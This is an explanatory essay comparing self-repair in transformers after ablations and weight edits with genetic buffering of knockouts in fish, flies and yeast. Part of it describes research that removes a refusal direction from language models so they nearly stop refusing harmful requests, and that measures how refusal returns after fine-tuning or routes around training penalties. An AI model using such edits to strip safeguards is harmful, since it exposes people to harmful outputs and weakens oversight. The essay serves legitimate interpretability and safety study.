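# Do trained networks compensate for targeted internal edits the way organisms buffer knockouts?

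## Edits, knockouts and three ways a function can survive

Biologists learn what a gene does by disabling it and looking for what goes wrong. Researchers who study neural networks do much the same with parts of a trained model. Both groups repeatedly find that when they remove a part, the function that seemed to depend on it continues, or stops and later returns. The question is whether networks survive damage through the same kinds of mechanism as organisms. This matters in practice because some developers remove unwanted behaviour from a language model by editing its internals, and other people then train that model further, which could bring the behaviour back.

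Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, found that zebrafish with a disabled *egfl7*, a blood-vessel gene, had no obvious defect, while embryos in which they blocked only the gene's product had severe vascular defects. Similarly, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five language models so that they almost stopped refusing harmful requests, but much of the refusal behavior returned after ordinary further training.

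These may be different phenomena. The mutant fish grew up with the mutation still in their DNA, whereas the language models went through 1,024 more training steps, which could change any of their weights. Explaining that difference requires some terms from both fields.

### Transformers and gradient training

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. For every token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. No layer replaces it. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write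 this as

zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where zˡ is the stream at one token after layer l, aˡ is the contribution of that layer's attention and mˡ the contribution of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one. The MLP looks only at the current token. It contains thousands of neurons, simple units that each take a weighted sum of the stream and pass it through a nonlinear function. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token.

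Elhage and colleagues point out that because layers add their outputs to the stream, information that one layer writes stays there until another layer deletes it, so layers far apart can communicate. Several components can also write the same information, and the sum that a later layer reads does not directly show which of them supplied it.

The weights are the numbers in all these matrices, and training sets them. The model processes a batch of examples, and a loss function scores how far its outputs are from the targets. The gradient gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

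θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model. In this plain form, the update depends only on the current weights and data, with no record of earlier weights or of any edit. If a deleted behaviour returns, that is because it lowers the loss on the new data or is a by-product of a change that does.

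### Genes, knockouts and knockdowns

A gene is a stretch of DNA. To use a gene that codes for a protein, the cell copies it into messenger RNA (mRNA) and builds the protein from that copy. Cells regulate how much mRNA and protein each gene yields, so the same genome can support very different levels of gene activity.

A knockout permanently disables a gene by changing its DNA, while a knockdown reduces the amount of working product without changing the DNA. The usual knockdown tool in zebrafish is the morpholino, a short synthetic strand that binds to an mRNA and can keep the cell from translating it. In *Genetic compensation*, El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017) collect cases from mice, plants, fish and human cells in which knocking out a gene and knocking it down have different effects. The knockout usually appears milder, which seems odd at first because it should cause a more complete loss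 of function.

About 15 percent of mouse gene knockouts are lethal during development, but knockouts without visible effects are common enough that the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) lists them among the drawbacks of knockout mice. A healthy-looking mutant is weak evidence of compensation. Balciunas (2018), in *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?*, gives two other explanations. First, the mutation may not have destroyed the gene's function, because cells can splice around the damaged stretch of mRNA and still make a partly working protein. Second, the mutant may have a defect that nobody tested for. A laboratory tank has no predators, for example, and a subtle metabolic fault may never show up there.

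Both doubts also apply to networks. An intervention may remove only part of what a component contributes, and the test prompts may not include the inputs for which the component matters.

### An edit that removes a direction

Researchers intervene on a network in two main ways. An ablation leaves the weights unchanged but removes a component's contribution while the model runs, by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to the value it takes on some other input. A weight edit is a single, deliberate change to the stored weights.

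The weight edit that matters most here works on a direction: a vector d of length 1 in the space of the residual stream, chosen because the amount of the stream that lies along it tracks or controls some behaviour. For a stream vector h that amount is the single number dᵀh. Now take a matrix W that writes into the stream, so that an internal activation z adds Wz to it. The edit is

W′ = W − d dᵀW

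Multiplying by dᵀ shows what the new matrix can write along d. Since d has length 1, dᵀd = 1, and so

dᵀW′ = dᵀW − (dᵀd) dᵀW
dᵀW′ = dᵀW − dᵀW = 0

W′z has no component along d for any z. If d were the first coordinate axis, the edit would set the first row of W to zero and leave the other rows unchanged. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) describes the same operation, an orthogonal projection, as one way to remove information about gender from a model's representations. It also interprets the projection geometrically, as sending each vector to the closest vector outside the unwanted subspace. In that sense, the edit changes each output as little as possible.

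To remove d from the stream completely, the edit must be applied to every matrix that writes to it, typically the token embedding and the output matrices of attention and the MLPs. A weaker version subtracts only a fraction a of d dᵀW, which leaves 1 − a of what W originally wrote along d. Glass and colleagues used the full edit on three of their models and a fraction tuned layer by layer on the other two.

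The edit does not change the matrices that read from the stream, so later layers would still react to d if anything wrote along it again. It also leaves every other direction intact, including any that carry related information.

### What is allowed to change

The most useful way to divide the cases is by what could change after the damage, which differs between the fish and the language models.

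Sometimes a function survives because a backup already existed. In an organism, this can be a second gene with an overlapping function. The counterpart in a transformer is self-repair, in which a behaviour partly survives an ablation with all weights fixed. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer contributed more to the output, partly compensating for the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes self-repair as imperfect and noisy.

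In other cases the system's own regulation responds to the damage. The activity of other genes changes while the genome stays fixed. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, study a form of this in which the cell destroys the faulty mRNA of a mutated gene, and that decay raises the activity of genes with similar sequences. The trigger is the decay rather than the missing protein, since mutants that lack the whole gene make no mRNA to destroy and do not show the response.

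Finally, a network's weights can change through fine-tuning, and the genomes in a population can change as new mutations arise and selection spreads the helpful ones. El-Brolosy and Stainier cite yeast that accumulate mutations in other genes of the affected pathway after a knockout.

The distinction between backup and response is not sharp. A later layer that contributes more after an ablation is, in a loose sense, responding. But it is applying the same weights to a different input, exactly as it would for a different prompt, and the ablation leaves no trace in those weights. A cell that has raised the activity of a related gene is in a different state, with more of that gene's product in it. This report therefore counts self-repair as backup, though someone who cared more about the change in activity than about what persists could reasonably classify it as response.

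Experimenters can distinguish the cases far more easily in networks, because they can freeze the weights, measure what survives right after the damage, and only then start training. Biologists can't pause an organism's regulation in this way. By the time they examine a mutant, its regulation has been running since the embryo formed, so any backup it already had is mixed with its response to the mutation. Comparing knockouts with knockdowns is partly a way around this problem.

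### One-off edits and standing constraints

Where the parameters can change, it matters a great deal whether the intervention stays in force. After the projection edit, W′ is an ordinary matrix and training may move any entry in it. Suppose training adds an update U. Along d the matrix now writes

dᵀ(W′ + U) = dᵀU

and nothing holds this at zero. Training can bring the behaviour back by writing along d again, in effect undoing the edit, or it can leave d empty and build the behaviour from other components. The second route is rerouting.

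A standing constraint is meant to close the route through d. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, wanted to stop a model from becoming broadly harmful while they fine-tuned it on narrow bad advice. At every training step they added a penalty to the loss whenever chosen internal features moved past their original level in the harmful direction:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

With enough extra training, the harmful behaviour gradually returned, and the evidence points to rerouting through features that the penalty did not cover. But under a penalty with any finite λ, training can still violate the constraint somewhat if this lowers the task loss enough. The claim that training can only work around a standing constraint is therefore strictly true only when the constraint is absolute, such as when the researcher projects d out of the activations at every step.

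Whether a knockout can be reversed depends on how it was made. A mutation that swaps one letter of DNA can mutate back. If the experimenter deletes the whole gene, an isolated population has no copy to restore and can regain the function only through the rest of its genome. A deletion happens once, like a weight edit, but it acts more like a standing constraint on later evolution. Ordinary training, by contrast, can restore what a projection removed from a weight matrix.

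### Measuring what came back

Because a behaviour can return with or without the edit being undone, a study of further training needs two separate quantities. Behavioural recovery is the share of the edit's effect on behaviour that further training removes. If R is the rate of the behaviour,

behavioural recovery = (R_after − R_edited) / (R_original − R_edited)

A model that refuses 90 percent of harmful requests before the edit, 10 percent after it and 50 percent after further training has recovered half of what the edit removed. This ratio is unstable when the edit had little effect. In a second experiment, Glass and colleagues edited their models to give shorter answers, but the edit shortened Qwen3-14B's answers only from 30.8 tokens to 17.1. Fine-tuning then added about 10 tokens, which counts as 71 percent recovery.

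Edit reversal is the share of the weight change itself that training undoes. Let E be the edit, the edited weights minus the original ones, and U the later training update. Glass and colleagues compute

edit reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖E‖² is the same sum for E with itself. An update that exactly cancels the edit scores 1. An update at right angles to the edit scores 0, however large it is.

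For the full projection edit, E = −d dᵀW, and the formula reduces to

edit reversal = (dᵀU)·(dᵀW) / ‖dᵀW‖²

The score counts new writing along d only to the extent that it matches the old pattern. The network could start using d again in a new way during training and still score close to zero, so a low score alone does not establish rerouting. Glass and colleagues also report a ratio based on the total strength of writing along d, which would capture new patterns too. Both measures stayed below 2 percent in all their runs, including those where most of the behaviour came back.

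Neither quantity shows what the same training would have done to an unedited model. Fine-tuning data can teach a behaviour to any model, so a rise after an edit may be partly ordinary learning. A control for this is to give an unedited copy the same further training and compare the two. Glass and colleagues did this with five models, and in four of them the control hardly mattered because the unedited copy's refusal rate moved by at most 3 percentage points. In the fifth, SOLAR-10.7B, fine-tuning raised the edited copy's refusal rate from 0.04 to 0.62 and the unedited copy's from 0.60 to 0.79. Recovery looks complete if the edited copy is compared only with the original model's 0.60. Compared with the unedited copy after the same training, the gap shrank from 0.56 to 0.17, or by about 70 percent, so the recovery was large but the edit still had an effect.

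Controls matter just as much when an edit seems to last. After reinforcement learning, the models edited for brevity averaged 59.4 tokens per answer, almost the same as right after the edit. The same training shortened the unedited copies' answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9, so it accounts for only a small part of the brevity. Experiments on populations need the same comparison. Yeast with an intact genome also adapt to the flask they grow in, so a knockout strain that grows faster after many generations may have adapted to the flask without making up for the lost gene.

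## Buffering that organisms have before a gene is lost

Some mutants look normal because their development would have reached the same result under many small disturbances. The British embryologist Conrad Waddington called this tendency canalization in 1942. In his account, natural selection shapes development to produce more or less normal organs even when the genes or the surroundings are abnormal, as long as the abnormalities are slight. If this is right, small genetic differences can build up in a population without any visible effect.

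Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, reported an experiment that revealed such differences. He kept pupae of a wild fruit fly strain from Edinburgh at 40 °C for four hours. About a third of them grew wings with a broken or missing crossvein, a short vein that links two longer ones. Without the heat shock, none did. He then bred only from the flies that had responded, and by the twentieth generation almost 98 percent of shocked flies lacked a normal crossvein. From the fourteenth generation on, a few flies also lacked it without any shock. By breeding from those, he produced lines in which 67 to 95 percent of flies had the defect at an ordinary 25 °C.

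Several genes on more than one chromosome contributed to the trait. Waddington argued that the original stock already contained the variants, since selection began to work immediately and new mutations could not have spread through so many flies in so few generations. He suggested that the variants' effects add up, and that no fly in the original stock carried enough of them to cross a threshold. If so, the normal flies differed genetically but still grew the same wing. A threshold alone is enough to hide small differences, so nothing had to compensate for a missing part.

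### Hsp90 and hidden variation

In the 1990s the protein Hsp90 became the leading candidate for a general buffer. Hsp90 is a chaperone, meaning that it helps other proteins fold, and it interacts directly or indirectly with about a tenth of all the proteins in the cell, according to *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*. Siegal and Masel (2012), in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, recount how Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist tested Hsp90 in flies in 1998. Flies with one defective copy of the Hsp90 gene, and so roughly half the normal dose, developed a wide range of abnormalities in their wings, eyes and legs. The abnormalities differed between strains, which suggests that they came from variants each strain already carried. As with the crossveins, selective breeding made the new traits persist after Hsp90 function returned to normal. Rutherford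 and Lindquist called Hsp90 a capacitor because it seemed to store genetic variation and release it when the protein ran short.

Experiments on *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, appeared to agree. When researchers inhibited Hsp90, different lines developed different abnormalities. But Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* that the same lines sometimes showed the same abnormalities with Hsp90 intact, though less often and more mildly. Inhibition may therefore have made plants within each line more variable without exposing many hidden differences between the lines.

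In 2010, Specchia and colleagues raised a more direct challenge. They found that losing Hsp90 activity can mobilize transposons, stretches of DNA that copy or move themselves around the genome and cause mutations where they land. They traced one fly abnormality to a new insertion, so at least that variant had not been hidden in the population beforehand. Siegal and Masel think the objection fails for most of the earlier work, because halving Hsp90 activity is enough to reveal variation, whereas mobilizing transposons seems to take a much larger loss. They also cite a transposon insertion found in wild flies that halves Hsp90 expression. Under inbreeding, which exposes hidden harmful variants, flies with this insertion lost fitness faster than others.

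Even at half dose, the buffering affects fewer traits than the early results suggested. Milton, Ulane and Rutherford (2006), in *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90*, compared flies that differed only in their Hsp90 alleles and found buffering mainly in traits that come in discrete steps and normally don't vary, such as the number of certain bristles. Waddington had proposed that his wing veins were threshold traits of this kind. Critics also doubted that evolution could use the variation Hsp90 hides, since many of the revealed forms look like deformities. The evidence on this point is more favorable to the capacitor idea. Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, bred lines in which the frequency of a deformed eye differed by up to 120-fold, and found no measurable difference in viability, lifespan or competitive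 fitness.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that natural selection has already filtered the variation in wild populations. Suppose Hsp90 hides the effects of some mutations and amplifies the effects of others. Selection can remove the amplified mutations if they do harm, but the hidden ones stay because selection can't act on them. A wild population will then contain mostly hidden variants even if Hsp90 hides only a minority of new mutations. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* concludes that a fair test needs variation that selection has not yet filtered.

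Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues ran that test in 94 yeast lines descended from a single ancestor. Earlier researchers had repeatedly restarted each line from one randomly chosen colony over about 2,062 generations, so selection had little chance to remove mutations. Each line had picked up about four single-letter mutations per haploid genome, along with changes in repetitive DNA. The team inhibited Hsp90 with a drug, photographed the cells and summarized their shapes in 29 composite traits. If Hsp90 buffers new mutations, inhibiting it should make the lines look more different from one another. Instead, the lines became significantly more alike in 7 of the 29 traits and significantly more different in none.

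The same drug tended to increase the differences in four collections of yeast that had been through natural selection, as earlier work would predict. But it tended to reduce them among 78 offspring of a cross between two distantly related strains, whose combinations of variants had never been exposed to selection. In every collection, the drug changed which strains looked most unusual much more than it changed the overall spread.

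This is good evidence that Hsp90 does not protect yeast cell shape against mutations in general. It is weaker evidence about fly bristles, and it does not change the fact that wild populations carry hidden variation. Siegal and Masel also ask whether Hsp90 is special. A screen for yeast genes that keep cell shape steady found an excess of genes for chromosome organization, but no excess of genes for chaperones.

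### Deleting yeast genes one at a time

The Hsp90 experiments weaken one protein and look at many variants. The complementary experiment removes each gene in turn from an otherwise normal genome, which biologists have done most completely in yeast. Giaever, Chu and colleagues deleted 5,916 yeast genes, about 96 percent of those known, in *Functional Profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae Genome*. They replaced each gene with a cassette carrying two short DNA tags unique to that strain, so they could grow thousands of strains in one flask and follow each one by the abundance of its tags.

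On rich glucose medium, 1,105 of the genes, or 18.7 percent, were essential. About 15 percent of the surviving deletion strains grew slowly, at 12 to 90 percent of the normal rate. Yeast can therefore lose any one of roughly 70 percent of its genes without dying or growing noticeably slower in that medium.

Duplicate genes are an obvious explanation. Weitzman (2003) reported that Gu and colleagues, in a genome-wide analysis of the deletion strains, found that deleting a gene was less often lethal if the gene had a duplicate. Giaever and colleagues saw the same pattern. By their criterion, 8.5 percent of the non-essential genes had a counterpart elsewhere in the yeast genome, compared with 1 percent of the essential ones. These results are consistent with duplicates backing each other up, but also with the genes that persist as duplicates tending to be less vital to begin with.

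*Buffering by gene duplicates* cites an estimate by Gu and colleagues that duplicates account for 23 to 59 percent of the cases in which yeast survives a gene deletion, and estimates of 15 to 28 percent from other studies. Such estimates may be too low because the deletion collection lacks some of the genes most likely to back each other up. Giaever and colleagues left these genes out because their close copies made them impossible to target individually.

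In mice, early analyses found that duplicate genes were about as likely to be essential as single ones. Su, Wang and Gu (2014) reanalyzed the knockouts in *Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness* and found a strong effect of duplicates, which depended on the age of the duplication. The mouse knockouts available at the time were biased toward ancient duplicates. Old copies have had longer to drift apart in function, which may be why they seemed to offer no protection.

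### Defects outside the test

Seven in ten overstates the share of yeast genes that have a backup, because mutants can have defects that the test misses. For example, yeast needs certain genes to live on the sugar galactose. When grown on glucose, it can lose those genes with little consequence and without another gene taking over, because there is no galactose to process.

To find such defects, Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under more than 1,100 chemical and environmental conditions. *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* cites their finding that 97 percent of yeast genes were required for optimal growth in at least one condition. I would not read too much into the exact number, because so many tests give each strain many chances to show a small defect, and the total depends on the cut-off for counting one. Still, very few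 genes appear to be dispensable in every condition.

Measuring growth alone also misses some effects of deleting a gene. Giaever and colleagues looked at 4,401 deletion strains under the microscope and found that about 15 percent had an abnormal cell shape. Other deletions change a cell's metabolism without changing its growth rate.

In yeast, a rise in a gene's activity under a given condition is a poor guide to whether the cell needs that gene there. Of the genes whose mRNA rose significantly when the cells grew on galactose, fewer than 7 percent were also needed for optimal growth on it. For cells in a concentrated solution of sorbitol, a sugar alcohol, the figure was 0.34 percent. Giaever and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that duplicate genes might explain part of it.

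### Copies, overlaps and whole networks

When something covers for a lost gene, it can do so in several ways. Strict redundancy is backup by identical parts. Yeast comes close to this with *ENA1*, *ENA2* and *ENA5*, the genes for the main pumps that push sodium out of the cell. These genes are so alike that Giaever and colleagues' automated method could not find a unique target in each. If one is lost, another can make essentially the same protein.

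Degeneracy is backup by different parts whose functions partly overlap. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that it occurs throughout biology. Whitacre (2009), in *Degeneracy*, gives the example of glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, which both break down glucose. Each can substitute for the other if necessary, though their overall effects on metabolism differ. A degenerate backup therefore works under some conditions and fails under others. Researchers differ in how they use the terms "degenerate" and "redundant". El-Brolosy and Stainier call genes redundant if their functions and expression patterns overlap, which would include many degenerate pairs.

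Partial overlap can also let spare capacity for one function cover a loss in another, even when no single component can perform both. For example, suppose Ann can do tasks 1 and 2, Ben can do 2 and 3, and Cleo can do 3 and 4. If task 1 loses its usual worker, Ann can move there from task 2, Ben can replace Ann, and Cleo can replace Ben, provided that task 4 can spare her. Spare capacity at task 4 has then covered the loss at task 1. If the workers were instead divided into groups of identical backups, spare workers in one group could not help any other group. Whitacre describes a simulation in which degenerate systems, which have this partial overlap, were more robust than one would expect from adding up such local substitutions.

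In distributed robustness, the behaviour of the whole network changes little when one part is changed or lost, even though no identifiable part takes over that part's job. Whitacre discusses computer models by Ciliberti and colleagues in which a set of genes regulate one another and settle into a pattern of activity. Many changes to the wiring left that pattern the same. By making a series of such changes, the researchers could reach networks that still produced the pattern but whose wiring differed from the starting network's almost as much as a random network's would.

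These categories have no sharp boundaries. Two duplicate genes start out redundant and become degenerate as they diverge, and the longer a chain of partial overlaps gets, the more it looks like distributed robustness. The practical difference is how many parts an experimenter has to remove before the function fails.

### Deleting two genes at once

That suggests the standard test for backup. If gene B covers for gene A, then a cell should survive the loss of either but not the loss of both. Geneticists call this synthetic lethality. They extend it to milder effects by comparing the double mutant's fitness with the fitness one would expect if the two deletions acted independently. Write f_A and f_B for the fitness of the single mutants relative to normal cells, and f_AB for that of the double mutant. *The Role of Protein Interactions in Mediating Essentiality and Synthetic Lethality* describes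 the usual expectation as the product of the two, so the size of the interaction is

ε = f_AB − f_A × f_B

If one deletion leaves 90 percent of normal fitness and the other 80 percent, the double mutant should have 72 percent. If it has 30 percent, ε is −0.42 and the combination is more harmful than expected. If it dies, ε is −0.72. A positive ε means that the pair does less damage than expected, which can happen when both genes act in the same chain of steps, because the second deletion does little further damage once the first has broken the chain.

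Tong, Evangelista and colleagues automated the test in *Systematic Genetic Analysis with Ordered Arrays of Yeast Deletion Mutants*. They crossed a strain carrying one mutation with an array of about 4,700 deletion strains and looked for double-mutant offspring that could not live. *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* extended this approach to about 23 million double mutants covering some 90 percent of yeast genes. It found around 550,000 negative interactions, a little over 2 percent of the pairs. Many of these slow growth rather than kill the cell, so synthetic lethality is rarer still. A yeast gene can therefore keep the cell alive as a backup for only a small set of other genes.

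Most of those partners are not copies of each other. *Buffering by gene duplicates* reports that only 2 percent of the yeast gene pairs whose joint loss causes sickness or death have detectably similar sequences. A search for backups by sequence similarity alone would therefore miss nearly all of these interactions. Duplicates are only a tiny share of all possible pairs, however, so the low figure doesn't make them unimportant.

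The double-deletion test can miss a backup that exists or suggest one that doesn't. If three genes can do the same job, deleting any two of them may have no effect, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that there was no backup. Two deletions can also each weaken the cell in unrelated ways and kill it together, even though neither gene could have done the other's job. When the double mutant dies, researchers still can't tell whether gene B was a backup all along or became more active only after gene A was lost, as in transcriptional adaptation. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a transformer by ablating two components separately and then together.

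### Selected for, or a by-product?

Language models are normally trained to minimise the loss of the intact model, not to keep working after a part is deleted. If organisms are robust only because selection favoured robustness itself, there is little reason to expect networks to be robust too. That expectation is much more reasonable if robustness tends to arise in any complex system that does its job well.

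Waddington held that natural selection canalizes development. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* supports a version of this with a model, and attributes high robustness to long periods of stabilizing selection, which removes individuals that stray too far from the best-adapted form. The paper interprets the Hsp90 results in yeast the same way, arguing that natural strains look well buffered because they have been through such selection, while new mutations have not.

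Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues attribute the same pattern to filtering, in which selection kept the variants that happened to be hidden. The cell need not have become any better at hiding new ones. Their laboratory lines seem to me to support this explanation, at least for Hsp90, because their ancestor had long been under natural selection, yet its Hsp90 did not generally buffer the mutations that arose afterwards.

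In theory, selection also has difficulty maintaining a gene purely as a backup, because the backup helps only individuals that have lost the original, and few have in any generation. A mutation that disables one of two identical genes does no immediate harm, so selection barely acts against it. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* explains that full redundancy after a duplication is expected to be short-lived, with most duplicates decaying. Those that survive have usually divided the original functions between them or acquired new ones. Selection then preserves each gene for its own function, and any remaining overlap provides some backup as a side effect.

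Network interactions can produce the same kind of benefit without a dedicated buffer. In *Channelling Evolution*, Niven (2004) discusses a proposal that networks of genes can limit variation in an organism's traits, and suggests that similar principles may govern ion channels in nerve cells. Whitacre argues that the conditions for a network of overlapping buffers are easy to meet, because each part only needs several functions that partly overlap with those of other parts. Engineers often avoid such designs because they make cause and effect hard to follow, but evolution does not select against them for that reason.

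Robustness to mutations could still evolve indirectly, as a by-product of selection for robustness to environmental change. Every organism faces changes in temperature and food, whereas a harmful new mutation in any particular gene is rare. A mechanism that evolved to keep development steady through those changes might also buffer some mutations. This is plausible for some of Hsp90's effects, because Hsp90 helps proteins fold under stress.

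I think the by-product account better explains most of the backup seen in yeast. It accounts for why partners are so often different genes rather than copies, and it doesn't require selection for rare emergencies. It also fits the finding that 97 percent of yeast genes matter under at least one condition. A gene that helps the cell live on some unusual food can persist for that reason alone, even if it also happens to compensate for the loss of another gene when the cell grows on glucose.

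## Self-repair in transformers whose weights do not change

Researchers discovered backup in transformers by accident. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) were tracing how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, because John is the giver. They found three heads that attend to the name that appears only once and copy it to the output, and called them name movers. They measured success by the difference between the two names' logits, the model's final scores for each name. The right name led by 3.56 on average.

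To check for other heads that did the same job, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about unrelated people. The gap fell by only 5 percent. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, now did the copying. Before the ablation, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the repeated name, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues also found two heads, which they called negative name movers, that work against the answer by lowering the logit of whichever name they attend to.

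A year later, McGrath and colleagues saw similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family when it completed facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. But they ablated whole attention layers and used only factual prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later ablated single heads on ordinary text and found repair in models of several families and sizes.

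### Direct and total effects

These studies compare two measures of what a component does. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with every other component held at its original value. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let everything after it recompute. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect the opposite, because an ablation should also disrupt later components that use the missing output.

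Self-repair is the gap between the two:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. Ablating it removes that contribution, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the network has compensated for 60 percent of the removed contribution. Self-repair can also be negative, when later components do worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

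In the Chinchilla model, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit after ablations in the middle of the network. Repair is much less regular on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found that repair after ablating a single head varied widely from one token to the next. For some heads, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how far the logit would fall. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so the model predicted better without a head that had been helping. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

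### Rescaling and opposing neurons

Some of the repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before a transformer turns the stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size. (Some models use a close variant.) Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the divisor falls and everything the other components wrote counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with S and S′ as the divisor before and after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda derive

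Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The loss is nearly 40 percent smaller, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

They estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because they looked only at the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and they capped the share for each token at between 0 and 100 percent. They say the result could also mean that the rescaling outweighs the head's whole effect in about 30 percent of cases.

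Further repair comes from neurons that normally offset part of the head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7x, the net gain is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and self-repair is 0.7x by the formula. Rushing and Nanda found that on any given token, a small number of neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved vary between prompts, though. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, no neuron was among the top ten for repair on more than 16 percent of tokens.

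In the earlier Chinchilla results, direct effects and compensation were most closely correlated at layer 23 of 32, where one explained 92 percent of the variance in the other. At that layer, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit and lowered it less after the edit.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation, which is this kind of opposition. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, intact and ablated, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

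They gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a statement and asked whether it was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the right verdict. They could then set a core neuron to any value between its activation on the statement and its activation on the partner, or beyond. With m as the midpoint of those two activations and Δ as the partner's activation minus the statement's, the neuron's value at dose λ is

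a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

The neuron has its normal value at λ = 1 and its value for the opposite statement at λ = −1. At λ = 0 it is midway between them and carries no information about which statement the model was given.

Any ablation of the core is also a dose, since solving the equation for λ shows that substituting a value v is the same as setting λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that m = 2 and Δ = −2. Setting the activation to zero gives λ = −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement itself does. The same procedure would give a different dose for another neuron or another pair of statements. Some of the irregularity that researchers see in self-repair could therefore come from the ablations.

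Next they measured what later parts of the network contributed at each dose. Most of these parts were single neurons, and the rest were comparable pieces of attention heads and MLPs. The paper calls them all directions, because each writes along one fixed line in the stream. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced the activation of one direction with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts disappeared. That loss is the direction's contribution, E. Within the normal range of doses, from 1 to −1, it roughly followed a straight line:

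E(λ) = own + γλ

The term *own* is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the direction depends on the core. The paper calls a direction a relay if γ is positive, meaning that it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if γ is negative.

One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B shows why a counterweight can look like a backup. Its own term is about −1.78 and its γ about −1.16, so on the line its contribution is about −2.94 in the intact model (λ = 1) and −1.78 with the core's signal removed (λ = 0). The neuron favours the wrong answer in both states, but less strongly after the removal. An experimenter who saw only these two states would record a gain of 1.16 logits and call it repair. The neuron began to support the right verdict only when the core was well past the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

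Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio is weak evidence about networks in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". The slope test also did not check whether the responses were linear. Better evidence of linearity comes from lines fitted at three doses, which explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in the contributions at two new doses between them, depending on the model. A slightly curved function predicted these contributions even better. The response is smooth and close to linear in this range, and it levels off outside it.

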